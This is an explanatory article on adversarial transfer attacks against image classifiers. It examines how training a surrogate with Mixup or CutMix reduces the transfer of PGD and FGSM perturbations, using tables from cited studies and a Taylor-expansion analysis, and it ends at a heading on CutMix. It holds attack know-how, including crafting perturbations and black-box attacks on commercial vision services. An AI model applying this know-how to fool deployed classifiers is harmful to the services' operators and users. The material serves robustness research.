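# Mixup and CutMix training of surrogate models and its effect on adversarial transfer

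## What are surrogate models, transfer attacks, Mixup and CutMix?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class, such as "cat" or "dog". An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. Attackers usually find the alteration by computing how the classifier's error depends on each pixel, which requires the network's internal weights. They often have no access to those weights, but they can still use a transfer attack. They train or download their own classifier, called the surrogate model, craft the alteration on it, and submit the altered image to the classifier they want to fool, called the target model.

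Transfer attacks work because separately trained networks share many of their mistakes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an earlier finding that networks with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that this happens anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of the time, depending on the surrogate, the target, the dataset and other factors. One of those factors is how the attacker trains the surrogate. Mixup and CutMix are two popular training methods that blend pairs of training images and their labels, and both change how useful the resulting network is as a surrogate.

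### How a transfer attack proceeds

*Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge* (Dingcheng Yang, Xiao and Yu, 2022) divides the attack into training, generating and attacking stages.

In the training stage, the attacker obtains a surrogate. It can be trained on the target's training data if those are public, or otherwise on a different dataset drawn from the same distribution. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly the network does on an image $x$ with correct label $y$. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single correct label is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to that label. Standard training, the baseline for everything that follows, uses unmixed images with one correct label each.

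In the generating stage the attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image. The quantity that guides the change is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels. It holds one number per pixel value, and the sign of that number shows whether raising or lowering the value will increase the loss. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

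$$\max_{\delta} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

Under this constraint, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight levels in either direction.

In the attack stage, the attacker submits $x+\delta$ to the target. This requires no gradients from the target and no earlier trial images, so the method is practical against commercial services. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes black-box attacks on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, and *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports successful attacks on the image classification service Clarifai.com.

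### FGSM and PGD

The simplest way to use the input gradient is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It takes a single step that spends the whole budget on every pixel:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Taking only the sign discards information about which pixels matter most, but the attacker has no reason to change the less important pixels by less, because the cap applies to each pixel separately. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model whose output is the dot product of the image with a weight vector $w$. Moving each of the $n$ pixel values by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight, and no other perturbation within the cap shifts it further. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values,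 so at a cap of 8/255, changes too small to see can together move the output by about $96m$.

For a deep network the linear picture holds only approximately, and the gradient at the original image becomes a poorer guide as the image moves away from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{t} + s\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

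Here $s$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection, which moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The projection is needed at common settings. For example, Dingcheng Yang and colleagues run their untargeted attacks, which use more elaborate iterated methods, for ten steps of size 2 with a budget of 16. Without the projection, ten steps in the same direction would move a pixel value 20 levels from where it began.

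In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

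However, an attack that does more damage to the surrogate may do little more to the target. *mixup* (Hongyi Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced Mixup, gives an example with two networks of the same design, both from standard training on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. On the network used to craft the perturbations, FGSM produced an error rate of 90.7% and a ten-step version of it produced 99.9%. On the second network, the error rates were 57.0% and 57.3%. An attacker therefore has reason to consider how the surrogate was trained as well as how many steps to take.

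### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The formulas above describe an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack seeks one particular wrong answer $t$. The attacker replaces the correct label with $t$ and steps downhill instead of uphill, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out for the one-step case:

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big).$$

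Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer than untargeted ones. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* found that untargeted examples transferred readily even between large models, but that targeted examples made with the methods of the time rarely transferred with their chosen wrong label. Attacking several surrogates at once helped. Later attackers also changed the loss and used more steps. For example, Dingcheng Yang and colleagues use 200 steps for targeted attacks and ten for untargeted ones.

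The gap remains wide in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Yechao Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), the main controlled comparison of surrogate training methods. The paper uses PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. The figures below are averages over three training runs, for surrogates with standard training and one target, a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network).

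| Perturbation budget | Untargeted success (%) | Targeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 54.3 | 18.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.9 | 39.4 |
| 16/255 | 92.8 | 55.7 |

A transfer success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the perturbation budget and the type of attack. At 16/255, an untargeted attack's success rate is close to 100%, which can hide differences between surrogates that are clear at 4/255.

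### How to count a success

The transfer success rate is the share of perturbed images crafted on the surrogate that fool the target. This rate can overstate the attack's effect, because classifiers also make mistakes on unaltered images. ResNet-101 networks like those in Hongyi Zhang and colleagues' experiment misclassify about 22% of ordinary ImageNet validation images, so the attack probably didn't cause all of the 57% error quoted above.

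Yechao Zhang and colleagues close this gap with a stricter test. Write $F$ for the surrogate's answer and $G$ for the target's. An untargeted transfer counts as successful only if

$$F(x) = G(x) = y, \qquad F(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad G(x+\delta) \neq y .$$

A transfer attack counts as successful only if both models classify the original image correctly and misclassify the perturbed one. Some studies count differently, so comparing surrogates within one study is more reliable than comparing raw percentages across studies.

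### Mixup

Mixup changes the training data and leaves the network and the loss function as they were. It draws two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ at random, with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, and trains on their weighted average:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j .$$

Each label is a list of numbers with a 1 for the correct class and 0 everywhere else, so the averaged label splits its weight between two classes. Suppose $x_i$ is a cat, $x_j$ is a dog and $\lambda = 0.7$. A pixel that is 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture becomes 170, and the mixed picture looks like a cat with a faint dog showing through. The mixed label is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog.

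The cross-entropy loss on this image is $-0.7\log p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3\log p_{\text{dog}}$, where $p_{\text{cat}}$ and $p_{\text{dog}}$ are the network's probabilities. With natural logarithms, the loss reaches its minimum of about 0.61 when the network outputs exactly 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 would give a loss of about 1.39. Training on such blends therefore pushes the probabilities to change in proportion as one image fades into another, whereas standard training doesn't directly constrain the probabilities between images.

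Mixup draws each new weight $\lambda$ from the Beta distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$, whose density on the interval from 0 to 1 is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$. When $\alpha = 1$, every weight is equally likely. Smaller values of $\alpha$ push $\lambda$ towards 0 or 1, so most images are nearly unmixed, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0, Mixup becomes standard training. Large values of $\alpha$ concentrate $\lambda$ around one half. Hongyi Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they found that values between 0.1 and 0.4 worked best and that large values made the network underfit.

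### CutMix

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, objected that Mixup's blends are ambiguous at every point and look like nothing in nature. Their method cuts a rectangle out of one image and fills the hole with the same region of another:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda) y_B .$$

The mask $M$ has the width and height of the image and is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 outside, and $\odot$ denotes multiplication pixel by pixel. Every pixel comes unblended from one image or the other, and CutMix mixes the labels in proportion to the area each image covers. To choose the rectangle, CutMix draws $\lambda$ from a Beta distribution (with $\alpha = 1$ in all of Yun and colleagues' main experiments), picks a centre at random, and sets the sides to $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times the image's width and height.

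With a 32 by 32 picture of a cat and $\lambda = 0.75$, CutMix makes each side of the patch $\sqrt{1 - \lambda} = 0.5$ times the side of the picture, so the patch measures 16 by 16. It covers 256 of the 1,024 pixels, and if it comes from a dog picture, the label is 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog. If a patch extends past the border, the algorithm trims it and recomputes $\lambda$ from the area that remains. Centred on a corner, the same patch would shrink to 8 by 8 pixels and the label would become about 0.94 cat and 0.06 dog.

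### The mixing probability

In their original form, both methods mix every training image. To study how the amount of mixing affects transfer, Yechao Zhang and colleagues introduce a mixing probability $p$, the probability that a given training image is mixed. They train surrogates at $p$ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and hold the Beta distribution at $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, so $\alpha$, which controls how evenly a mixed image is divided between its sources, stays at 1. Both settings apply only while the surrogate is training. Mixing images while crafting the perturbation is a separate technique and has the opposite effect on transfer.

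### Why practitioners use them

The main attraction of Mixup and CutMix is that each improves accuracy with a few lines of code and very little extra computation. Yun and colleagues compared both with standard training, which still included the usual random crops and flips, and measured the percentage of unaltered test images that each network misclassified. PyramidNet-200 is a deeper convolutional network, and CIFAR-100 is a counterpart of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

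| Network and dataset | Standard training | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.68 | 22.58 | 21.40 |
| PyramidNet-200, CIFAR-100 | 16.45 | 15.63 | 14.47 |
| PyramidNet-200, CIFAR-10 | 3.85 | 3.09 | 2.88 |

CutMix improves ImageNet accuracy by 2.28 points, more than the 1.99 points that Yun and colleagues attribute to deepening the network from 50 layers to 152. Mixup also makes it harder for a network to memorise wrong labels. When Hongyi Zhang and colleagues replaced a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, the error at the end of training was 16.6% with standard training and 6.4% with Mixup. CutMix also helps networks locate objects, which Yun and colleagues attribute to practice in recognising objects from partial views. They released their trained networks, so an attacker who downloads an accurate model can end up with a CutMix surrogate.

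Dingcheng Yang et al. and Yechao Zhang et al. both found that surrogates trained with Mixup or CutMix are more accurate, but their adversarial perturbations transfer less well. This is surprising because a more accurate surrogate should be a better stand-in for an accurate target, and some earlier work on transfer had suggested this.

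## How much transfer is lost when the surrogate is trained with Mixup or CutMix?

The size of the loss depends heavily on the experiment. On CIFAR-10, Yechao Zhang and colleagues found that an untargeted attack with a budget of 8/255 fooled a ResNet-50 target 79.9% of the time when the surrogate had standard training, but only 31.3% with heavy Mixup and 19.5% with heavy CutMix. On ImageNet, Dingcheng Yang and colleagues used a stronger attack and a larger budget, and the average success rate fell much less, from about 60% to 54% with Mixup and 52% with CutMix. In both studies, mixing lowered the success rate against every target.

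### The loss on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette

Yechao Zhang and colleagues varied how the surrogate was trained but kept its architecture fixed within each dataset. For CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch for 200 epochs. For ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they used images of 224 by 224 pixels. They took ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on the ten classes for 50 epochs.

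The study trained three surrogates per training method, each from a different random seed. It ran PGD on them at three budgets and tested the perturbed images on four targets per dataset, all with standard training. The CIFAR-10 targets were a ResNet-50, a VGG16, an Inception-v3 and a DenseNet-121, so none shared the surrogate's exact architecture. The PGD results cover the study's lightest and heaviest mixing, with mixing probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9.

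The table covers one target model per dataset, a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 for ImageNette, at a budget of 8/255. All figures are percentages. The success rates are averages over the three seeds, and the accuracies on unaltered test images come from a single seed.

| Surrogate's training (mixing probability) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 untargeted success | CIFAR-10 targeted success | ImageNette accuracy | ImageNette untargeted success |
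|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.40 | 79.9 | 39.4 | 96.74 | 42.7 |
| Mixup (0.1) | 95.04 | 57.1 | 17.0 | 97.10 | 22.7 |
| Mixup (0.9) | 96.13 | 31.3 | 6.1 | 97.58 | 12.0 |
| CutMix (0.1) | 95.45 | 46.4 | 10.7 | 97.10 | 18.1 |
| CutMix (0.9) | 95.93 | 19.5 | 2.8 | 97.73 | 9.3 |

Chance differences between training runs can't explain gaps this large. The error bars on the CIFAR-10 untargeted figures range from 0.4 to 3.6 points, and the smallest loss in that column is 22.8 points. Each of the four mixing surrogates also did worse than the standard one in all 48 combinations of two datasets, two attack types, three budgets and four targets.

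Some of those differences are tiny, mostly where the attack hardly worked to begin with. For example, at 4/255 on ImageNette, the standard surrogate fooled a MobileNetV2 target 7.6% of the time and the light Mixup surrogate 7.2%, a difference within the error bars.

The extra accuracy of the mixing surrogates does not directly raise or lower the success rates that Yechao Zhang and colleagues report. They count a success only when both models classify the original image correctly, so a more accurate surrogate can have more eligible images. The rate must be a share of these images rather than of the whole test set, because some of their other surrogates reach 100.0% without classifying every test image correctly.

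The test also requires the perturbed image to fool the surrogate. If PGD failed more often on surrogates trained with Mixup or CutMix, the transfer rate would fall for that reason alone. Across all the training methods in the study, how often the attack fooled the surrogate correlated only weakly with how often it fooled the target, with correlations between −0.16 and 0.20 depending on the target and perturbation budget. Failed attacks on the surrogate are therefore unlikely to explain poor transfer in general, but these correlations pool many training methods and don't rule out that explanation for Mixup and CutMix.

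### A small amount of mixing does much of the damage

Training the surrogate with a mixing probability of 0.1 lowers untargeted success by 22.8 points with Mixup and 33.5 points with CutMix. At that probability, a surrogate trained for 200 epochs is trained on each image about 180 times in its original form and about 20 times as part of a mixture. Raising the probability to 0.9 increases the losses to 48.6 and 60.4 points, so about half of the loss at 0.9 is already present at 0.1.

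In the other two columns, light mixing causes an even larger share of the transfer loss seen with heavy mixing. On ImageNette, the share is about two thirds for Mixup and three quarters for CutMix, and the shares for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 are similar. Separate runs with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, include surrogates with a mixing probability of 0.5. Their success rates fall between those at 0.1 and 0.9, usually closer to those at 0.9.

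An attacker who downloads a network can't choose the mixing probability. The original recipe mixes every image, so the 0.9 rows are probably the better guide to how a typical Mixup or CutMix network would perform as a surrogate. The 0.1 rows matter more for an attacker who trains a surrogate and hopes to gain some accuracy from a little mixing without losing transfer. On this evidence, even a little mixing reduces transfer substantially.

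At the same mixing probability, CutMix reduced transfer more than Mixup in all the CIFAR-10 comparisons and nearly all the ImageNette ones. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods may change the training data by different amounts at the same probability. Yechao Zhang and colleagues also kept $\alpha$ at 1 throughout, so their results don't show how much transfer would remain with the smaller values that Hongyi Zhang and colleagues recommended for ImageNet.

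### Larger budgets and targeted attacks

An attacker might try to make up for a poor surrogate by allowing a larger perturbation. The next table gives untargeted success rates against the ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10 at all three perturbation budgets.

| Surrogate's training (mixing probability) | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.3 | 79.9 | 92.8 |
| Mixup (0.1) | 34.7 | 57.1 | 76.6 |
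| Mixup (0.9) | 18.5 | 31.3 | 49.9 |
| CutMix (0.1) | 29.3 | 46.4 | 63.3 |
| CutMix (0.9) | 13.5 | 19.5 | 29.4 |

With light Mixup, the loss shrinks from 22.8 points at 8/255 to 16.2 at 16/255. This narrowing is partly a ceiling effect, since the standard surrogate has little room left to improve. The heavy Mixup loss narrows by a similar amount, from 48.6 to 42.9 points. The heavy CutMix loss instead grows with the budget, from 40.8 points at the smallest to 60.4 and then 63.4 at the larger two.

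Adversarial examples from the heavy CutMix surrogate fool all four CIFAR-10 targets less often with a perturbation budget of 16/255 than examples from the standard surrogate do with 4/255. The heavy Mixup surrogate at 16/255 roughly matches the standard surrogate at 4/255, doing slightly better against two of the targets and worse against the other two.

Targeted attacks lose fewer percentage points because they start lower, but they lose a larger share of their successes. At 8/255, the heavy CutMix surrogate keeps about a quarter of the standard surrogate's untargeted success and 7% of its targeted success. For heavy Mixup, the shares are 39% and 15%. A possible reason is that an untargeted perturbation can succeed by pushing the target model towards any of nine wrong classes, while a targeted one needs a particular direction to have the same effect on both networks. If mixing makes that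 less likely, targeted attacks should lose a larger share of their success.

Targeted success rates on ImageNette are lower still. Even at 16/255 against DenseNet-121, the easiest of the four targets, the rate falls from 60.3% with a standard surrogate to 3.7% with heavy Mixup and 2.5% with heavy CutMix.

### A smaller loss on ImageNet

Dingcheng Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 surrogates on the full ImageNet dataset and attacked 1,000 images with TI-DI-MI-TG, an iterative attack with several additions meant to keep the perturbation from fitting the surrogate too closely. The attack uses momentum to carry over part of the previous steps' direction, randomly transforms the image before each gradient calculation, and smooths the resulting gradient with a 7 by 7 filter. It also uses the transformed gradient, a component from a more recent attack. The perturbation budget was 16 on the 0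 to 255 pixel scale.

Dingcheng Yang and colleagues tested nine targets. Three are undefended Inception networks (Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2). The other six are defended. Three of these are Inception networks trained to resist attacks, one removes noise from the image before classifying it, one resizes and pads the image at random, and one took third place in a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. The averages below, in percent, are calculated from the success rates they report for each target.

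| Surrogate's training | Three undefended targets | Six defended targets | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.5 | 53.4 | 60.4 |
| Mixup | 70.8 | 44.9 | 53.5 |
| CutMix | 66.1 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

Training the surrogate with Mixup lowers the attack's success rate by 3.7 points against the undefended targets and 8.5 points against the defended ones. CutMix lowers it by a little over 8 points against both groups, but this is a larger share of the successes against defended targets because the starting rate is lower. The largest loss is 12.4 points, for the Mixup surrogate against the 2017 competition entry, and the smallest is 3.3 points, for the same surrogate against Inception-v4.

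The small losses are uncertain because Dingcheng Yang and colleagues give no error bars for these surrogates, and retraining a network from another seed can change its success rate by a few points. In the CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255, the error bars on the standard surrogate were between 1.2 and 3.5 points, so a loss of 3.7 points for Mixup against undefended targets could partly reflect an unlucky training run. Agreement across the nine targets is weaker evidence than it might seem, because every target received perturbations from the same surrogate. An unlucky run is less likely to explain the CutMix losses or the Mixup losses against defended targets.

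Dingcheng Yang and colleagues also don't report how accurate the three ResNet-18 surrogates are on unaltered images. They used $\alpha = 1$ for Mixup, which is above the range that worked best on ImageNet for Hongyi Zhang and colleagues, and ResNet-18 is a small network for that dataset. If Mixup made the surrogate less accurate than the standard one, that might explain some of the lost transfer. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNette comparisons don't have this problem because their Mixup and CutMix surrogates are more accurate than the standard ones.

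### Why the two studies find such different losses

The two studies differ in dataset, attack, budget, targets and training recipe, and neither varies these one at a time. Some explanations are still less likely than others.

The perturbation budget doesn't explain why heavy Mixup and CutMix reduced transfer much more on ImageNette than on ImageNet. Yechao Zhang and colleagues also used a budget of 16/255, and the standard surrogate's average success over the four targets was 59.1% on ImageNette, almost the same as the 60.4% on ImageNet. Heavy Mixup lowered success on ImageNette by 34 points and heavy CutMix by 43 points, compared with 7 and 8 points on ImageNet. A ceiling effect can't explain the difference either, since both standard averages are well below 100%. Image size and subject matter can't fully explain it, because ImageNette consists of ImageNet photographs.

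The attack is a stronger candidate. Against the three undefended ImageNet targets, one-step FGSM on the standard ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded 40.6% of the time on average, and TI-DI-MI-TG succeeded 74.5% of the time. An attack that smooths and averages gradients may recover useful directions that plain PGD misses on a mixing surrogate. Yechao Zhang and colleagues tried momentum and random input transformations, but they report those results only for standard surrogates and for surrogates designed to transfer well. Dingcheng Yang and colleagues report their plain mixing surrogates only under their strongest attack. It is therefore a guess that the stronger attack narrows the gap, but running both attacks on the same surrogates would be enough to test this.

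The training recipe may matter as well. One study trained from scratch on 1,000 classes, and the other used ten classes, either training from scratch or fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, every surrogate in the comparison classified at least 99.99% of the training images correctly, far above a ResNet-18's training accuracy on ImageNet. Mixing may have a larger effect on a network that would otherwise fit its training set perfectly, but neither study tests this.

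Until someone separates these factors, the ImageNet figures are more relevant to an attacker who uses a modern combination of techniques on a large dataset. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNette figures are better evidence that mixing itself reduces transfer, because they come from repeated training runs with two mixing strengths and known accuracies.

By contrast, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) found no strong correlation between data augmentation and transfer success when attacking commercial image recognition services in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, according to Yechao Zhang and colleagues. But when Zhang's group ran its own tests on three commercial services, Mixup and CutMix surrogates had lower success in most cases.

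### More accurate surrogates can transfer worse

On CIFAR-10, heavy Mixup reduced the error rate on unaltered test images from 5.60% to 3.87% and reduced untargeted transfer by more than half. Among the five ImageNette surrogates, the more accurate ones had lower transfer, although the two with light mixing tied in accuracy. The same pattern held on CIFAR-10 except between the two heavily mixed surrogates, whose accuracies differed by only 0.2 points in a single run.

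These results count against the claim in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wang and Farnia, 2022) that a surrogate which generalises better also produces more transferable perturbations. A common measure of generalisation is the gap between a network's accuracy on its training images and on new ones, with a smaller gap being better. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 5.60 points for the standard surrogate, 3.87 for heavy Mixup and 4.06 for heavy CutMix. If a smaller gap were enough to improve transfer, the heavy Mixup and CutMix surrogates should have transferred best of the five, but they transferred worst.

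The gaps between training and test accuracy on ImageNette are weaker evidence. The heavy Mixup surrogate has a training accuracy of 84.23% and a test accuracy of 97.58%. A network is unlikely to do so much worse on the photographs it was trained on, so the training accuracy was probably measured on mixed images, which are harder to classify. The test accuracies don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion as the CIFAR-10 results.

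Other surrogates in the same study suggest that accuracy is generally a poor predictor of transfer. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that searches for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. On CIFAR-10, the SAM surrogate was 95.20% accurate, between the light Mixup and light CutMix surrogates. Its untargeted success rate at 8/255 against the ResNet-50 target was 97.5%, compared with 57.1% and 46.4% for the other two. A surrogate trained with a penalty on the size of its input gradient was less accurate than the standard one, at 92.76%, but its attacks still succeeded 96.0% of the time.

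Yechao Zhang and colleagues also calculated the correlation between accuracy and transfer success across their surrogates, separately for each of 24 combinations of target and budget. The coefficients range from −0.26 to 0.29, so differences in accuracy account for at most about 8% of the variation in success. All eight coefficients are positive at 4/255 and all eight are negative at 16/255. However, nearly all of these surrogates were good classifiers, and correlations within such a narrow range of accuracy don't show how a really poor classifier would perform.

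### What remains of the link between generalisation and transfer

Wang and Farnia's evidence came from one particular way of improving generalisation. Yechao Zhang and colleagues explain that they used spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer's weight matrix can stretch its input, and that both generalisation and transfer improved. The maximum stretch of a matrix $W$ is its spectral norm, $\sigma(W)$. For a network with layers $W_1, \dots, W_k$ and output $f(x)$ before conversion to probabilities, the product of these norms gives a loose upper limit on how quickly the output can change with the image:

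$$\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2 \le \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(W_i).$$

Smaller spectral norms therefore tend to make a network's output and loss change more gently around each image. Yechao Zhang and colleagues think the perturbations transfer better because of this extra smoothness. On their reading, spectral normalisation improves both generalisation and transfer, but the better generalisation doesn't cause the better transfer. Wang and Farnia's result can then hold for spectral normalisation, and perhaps for similar methods, but not for Mixup and CutMix. The mixing results refute a general rule drawn from the experiment, but not the experiment itself.

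In *Going Further*, a paper on the timing of training and on SAM, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) give independent evidence that a surrogate's accuracy can rise while its transfer falls. They didn't test any surrogate trained with Mixup or CutMix, so the paper doesn't replicate the mixing result. They trained ResNet-50 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and measured the average attack success rate against ten targets at a budget of 4/255. The rate was 70.2% when they stopped training at epoch 54, shortly after a scheduled drop in the learning rate, and 56.1% after the full 150 epochs. Accuracy on unaltered images kept rising towards the end of training while transfer declined.

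Gubri and colleagues found a second example in SAM, a training method with a setting for how large a neighbourhood of weights must have low loss. Unusually large neighbourhoods produced the best surrogates. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained this way had a transfer success rate of 48.8%, compared with 17.8% for ordinary training, but its accuracy was lower, at 74.5% compared with 75.7%. With the neighbourhood size that SAM's inventors used, accuracy and transfer both improved on CIFAR-10. Accuracy can therefore change in the same direction as transfer or in the opposite direction, depending on the training method, which fits the weak correlations described above.

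Generalisation probably matters more when the surrogate has very little data. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) describes attackers who train each surrogate on only 20 images. Networks trained on so few images easily memorise them and learn little that applies to others. Surrogates that learned by reconstructing images overfitted less, were more accurate on unaltered images and produced more transferable perturbations than conventionally trained ones. At a perturbation budget of 0.1 (about 25/255), they worked better against some ImageNet targets than a surrogate trained on the same 1.2 million images as the targets.

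In that setting, mixing might help an attacker more than it hurts, because blending 20 images in different proportions provides many new training examples. The transfer losses on CIFAR-10, ImageNette and ImageNet all come from surrogates trained on plenty of data, and most of those surrogates were accurate without mixing. These results are a weak basis for predicting how mixing would affect a surrogate that can barely classify.

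## Do Mixup and CutMix flatten the surrogate's gradients or move its decision boundaries?

Mixup makes a network's output change more gradually between training images and widens the zone of uncertainty around its decision boundaries. In theory, CutMix has a related effect. But at the training images, both methods can make the loss more curved. Flatter gradients are a poor explanation for the drop in transfer, because the usual attacks don't use the gradient's size and surrogates trained to have small gradients transfer unusually well. On CIFAR-10 at a large perturbation budget, transfer drops partly because PGD finds poor perturbations on these surrogates, but there is no sign of this on ImageNette.

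### Mixup as a gradient penalty

*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Linjun Zhang, Deng et al., 2020) rewrites the Mixup loss as the ordinary training loss plus three extra terms. The derivation starts from the fact that the loss is linear in the label, so labelling an image 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog gives the same expected loss as labelling it "cat" with probability 0.7 and "dog" with probability 0.3.

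Mixup is therefore equivalent, on average, to keeping each image's label and moving the image a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the way towards another training image. The image with the larger weight is more likely to supply the label, so $\lambda$ now follows $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha+1,\alpha)$ and the average fraction is $\alpha/(2\alpha+1)$. This is a third at $\alpha = 1$ and a seventh at $\alpha = 0.2$.

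If the movement is small, a second-order Taylor expansion around the original image gives a good approximation to the loss. Take two classes with labels $y = 0$ and $y = 1$. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output before conversion to a probability, $p_i$ the probability it gives to class 1 on training image $x_i$, and $r$ a randomly chosen training image. Then

$$L_{\text{mix}} \approx L_{\text{standard}} + R_1 + R_2 + R_3,$$

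$$R_1 = \frac{a_1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top \mathbb{E}_r[r-x_i],$$

$$R_2 = \frac{a_2}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[(\nabla f(x_i)^\top(r-x_i))^2\big],$$

$$R_3 = \frac{a_2}{2n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[(r-x_i)^\top\nabla^2 f(x_i)(r-x_i)\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the averages of $1-\lambda$ and $(1-\lambda)^2$, which equal 1/3 and 1/6 when $\alpha = 1$.

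$R_2$ is the gradient penalty. It is never negative and grows with the square of the output's slope along the line from one training image to another. $R_3$ depends on the output's curvature. $R_1$ and $R_3$ can each be positive or negative, so they aren't penalties in the same sense.

Two details of $R_2$ matter for transfer. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 when $p_i = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p_i = 0.99$, so the penalty mainly affects images with uncertain predictions. The penalty also covers only directions in which training images differ from one another, so a steep slope in a direction along which they barely vary adds almost nothing to it. Mixup could therefore change the direction of the gradient as well as its size, by suppressing some components but not others.

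### How far the approximation holds

The Taylor expansion requires $f$ to be twice differentiable and is accurate only when $1-\lambda$ is close to zero. The surrogates in the transfer experiments were trained with $\alpha = 1$. At that setting, if two images differ by 90 levels at some pixel, mixing them moves the pixel by 30 levels on average, whereas an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move it by at most 8. The expansion may be inaccurate over such distances.

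Linjun Zhang and colleagues checked the approximation by training with the original loss and with the approximate loss, and the loss curves were similar. But they used only logistic regression and a two-layer network on the two-moons dataset (two interlocking crescents of points in a plane), so the result is weak evidence that the approximation holds for a ResNet-18 trained on photographs.

The curvature term $R_3$ also vanishes for many networks. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network built from these units is piecewise linear, so $\nabla^2 f$ is zero except where the pieces meet. The network's slope can still change sharply there, but a second-order expansion at a single point doesn't capture that change.

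Linjun Zhang and colleagues used the expansion to show that, for a two-class ReLU network that classifies its training set correctly, the approximate Mixup loss is at least as large as an approximation of the loss under attack. Reducing the Mixup loss therefore limits how much damage a small perturbation can do to the network itself. The size of the perturbations covered by this guarantee depends on the alignment between each input and the gradient at that input. The smallest alignment (the absolute cosine of the angle) was 0.061 after training in a test on 100 artificial data points. With $\alpha = 1$, that value would protect against perturbations of about 2% of the length of the shortest input. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to small attacks, which tend to be single-step.

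*Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (Eghbalzadeh, Zellinger and colleagues, 2023) tested five augmentation methods, including Mixup and CutMix, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The newer methods improved robustness only when combined with classical augmentations such as flips and rotations, and could reduce it when used alone. The augmentation probability also significantly affected robustness.

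### The corresponding penalty for CutMix

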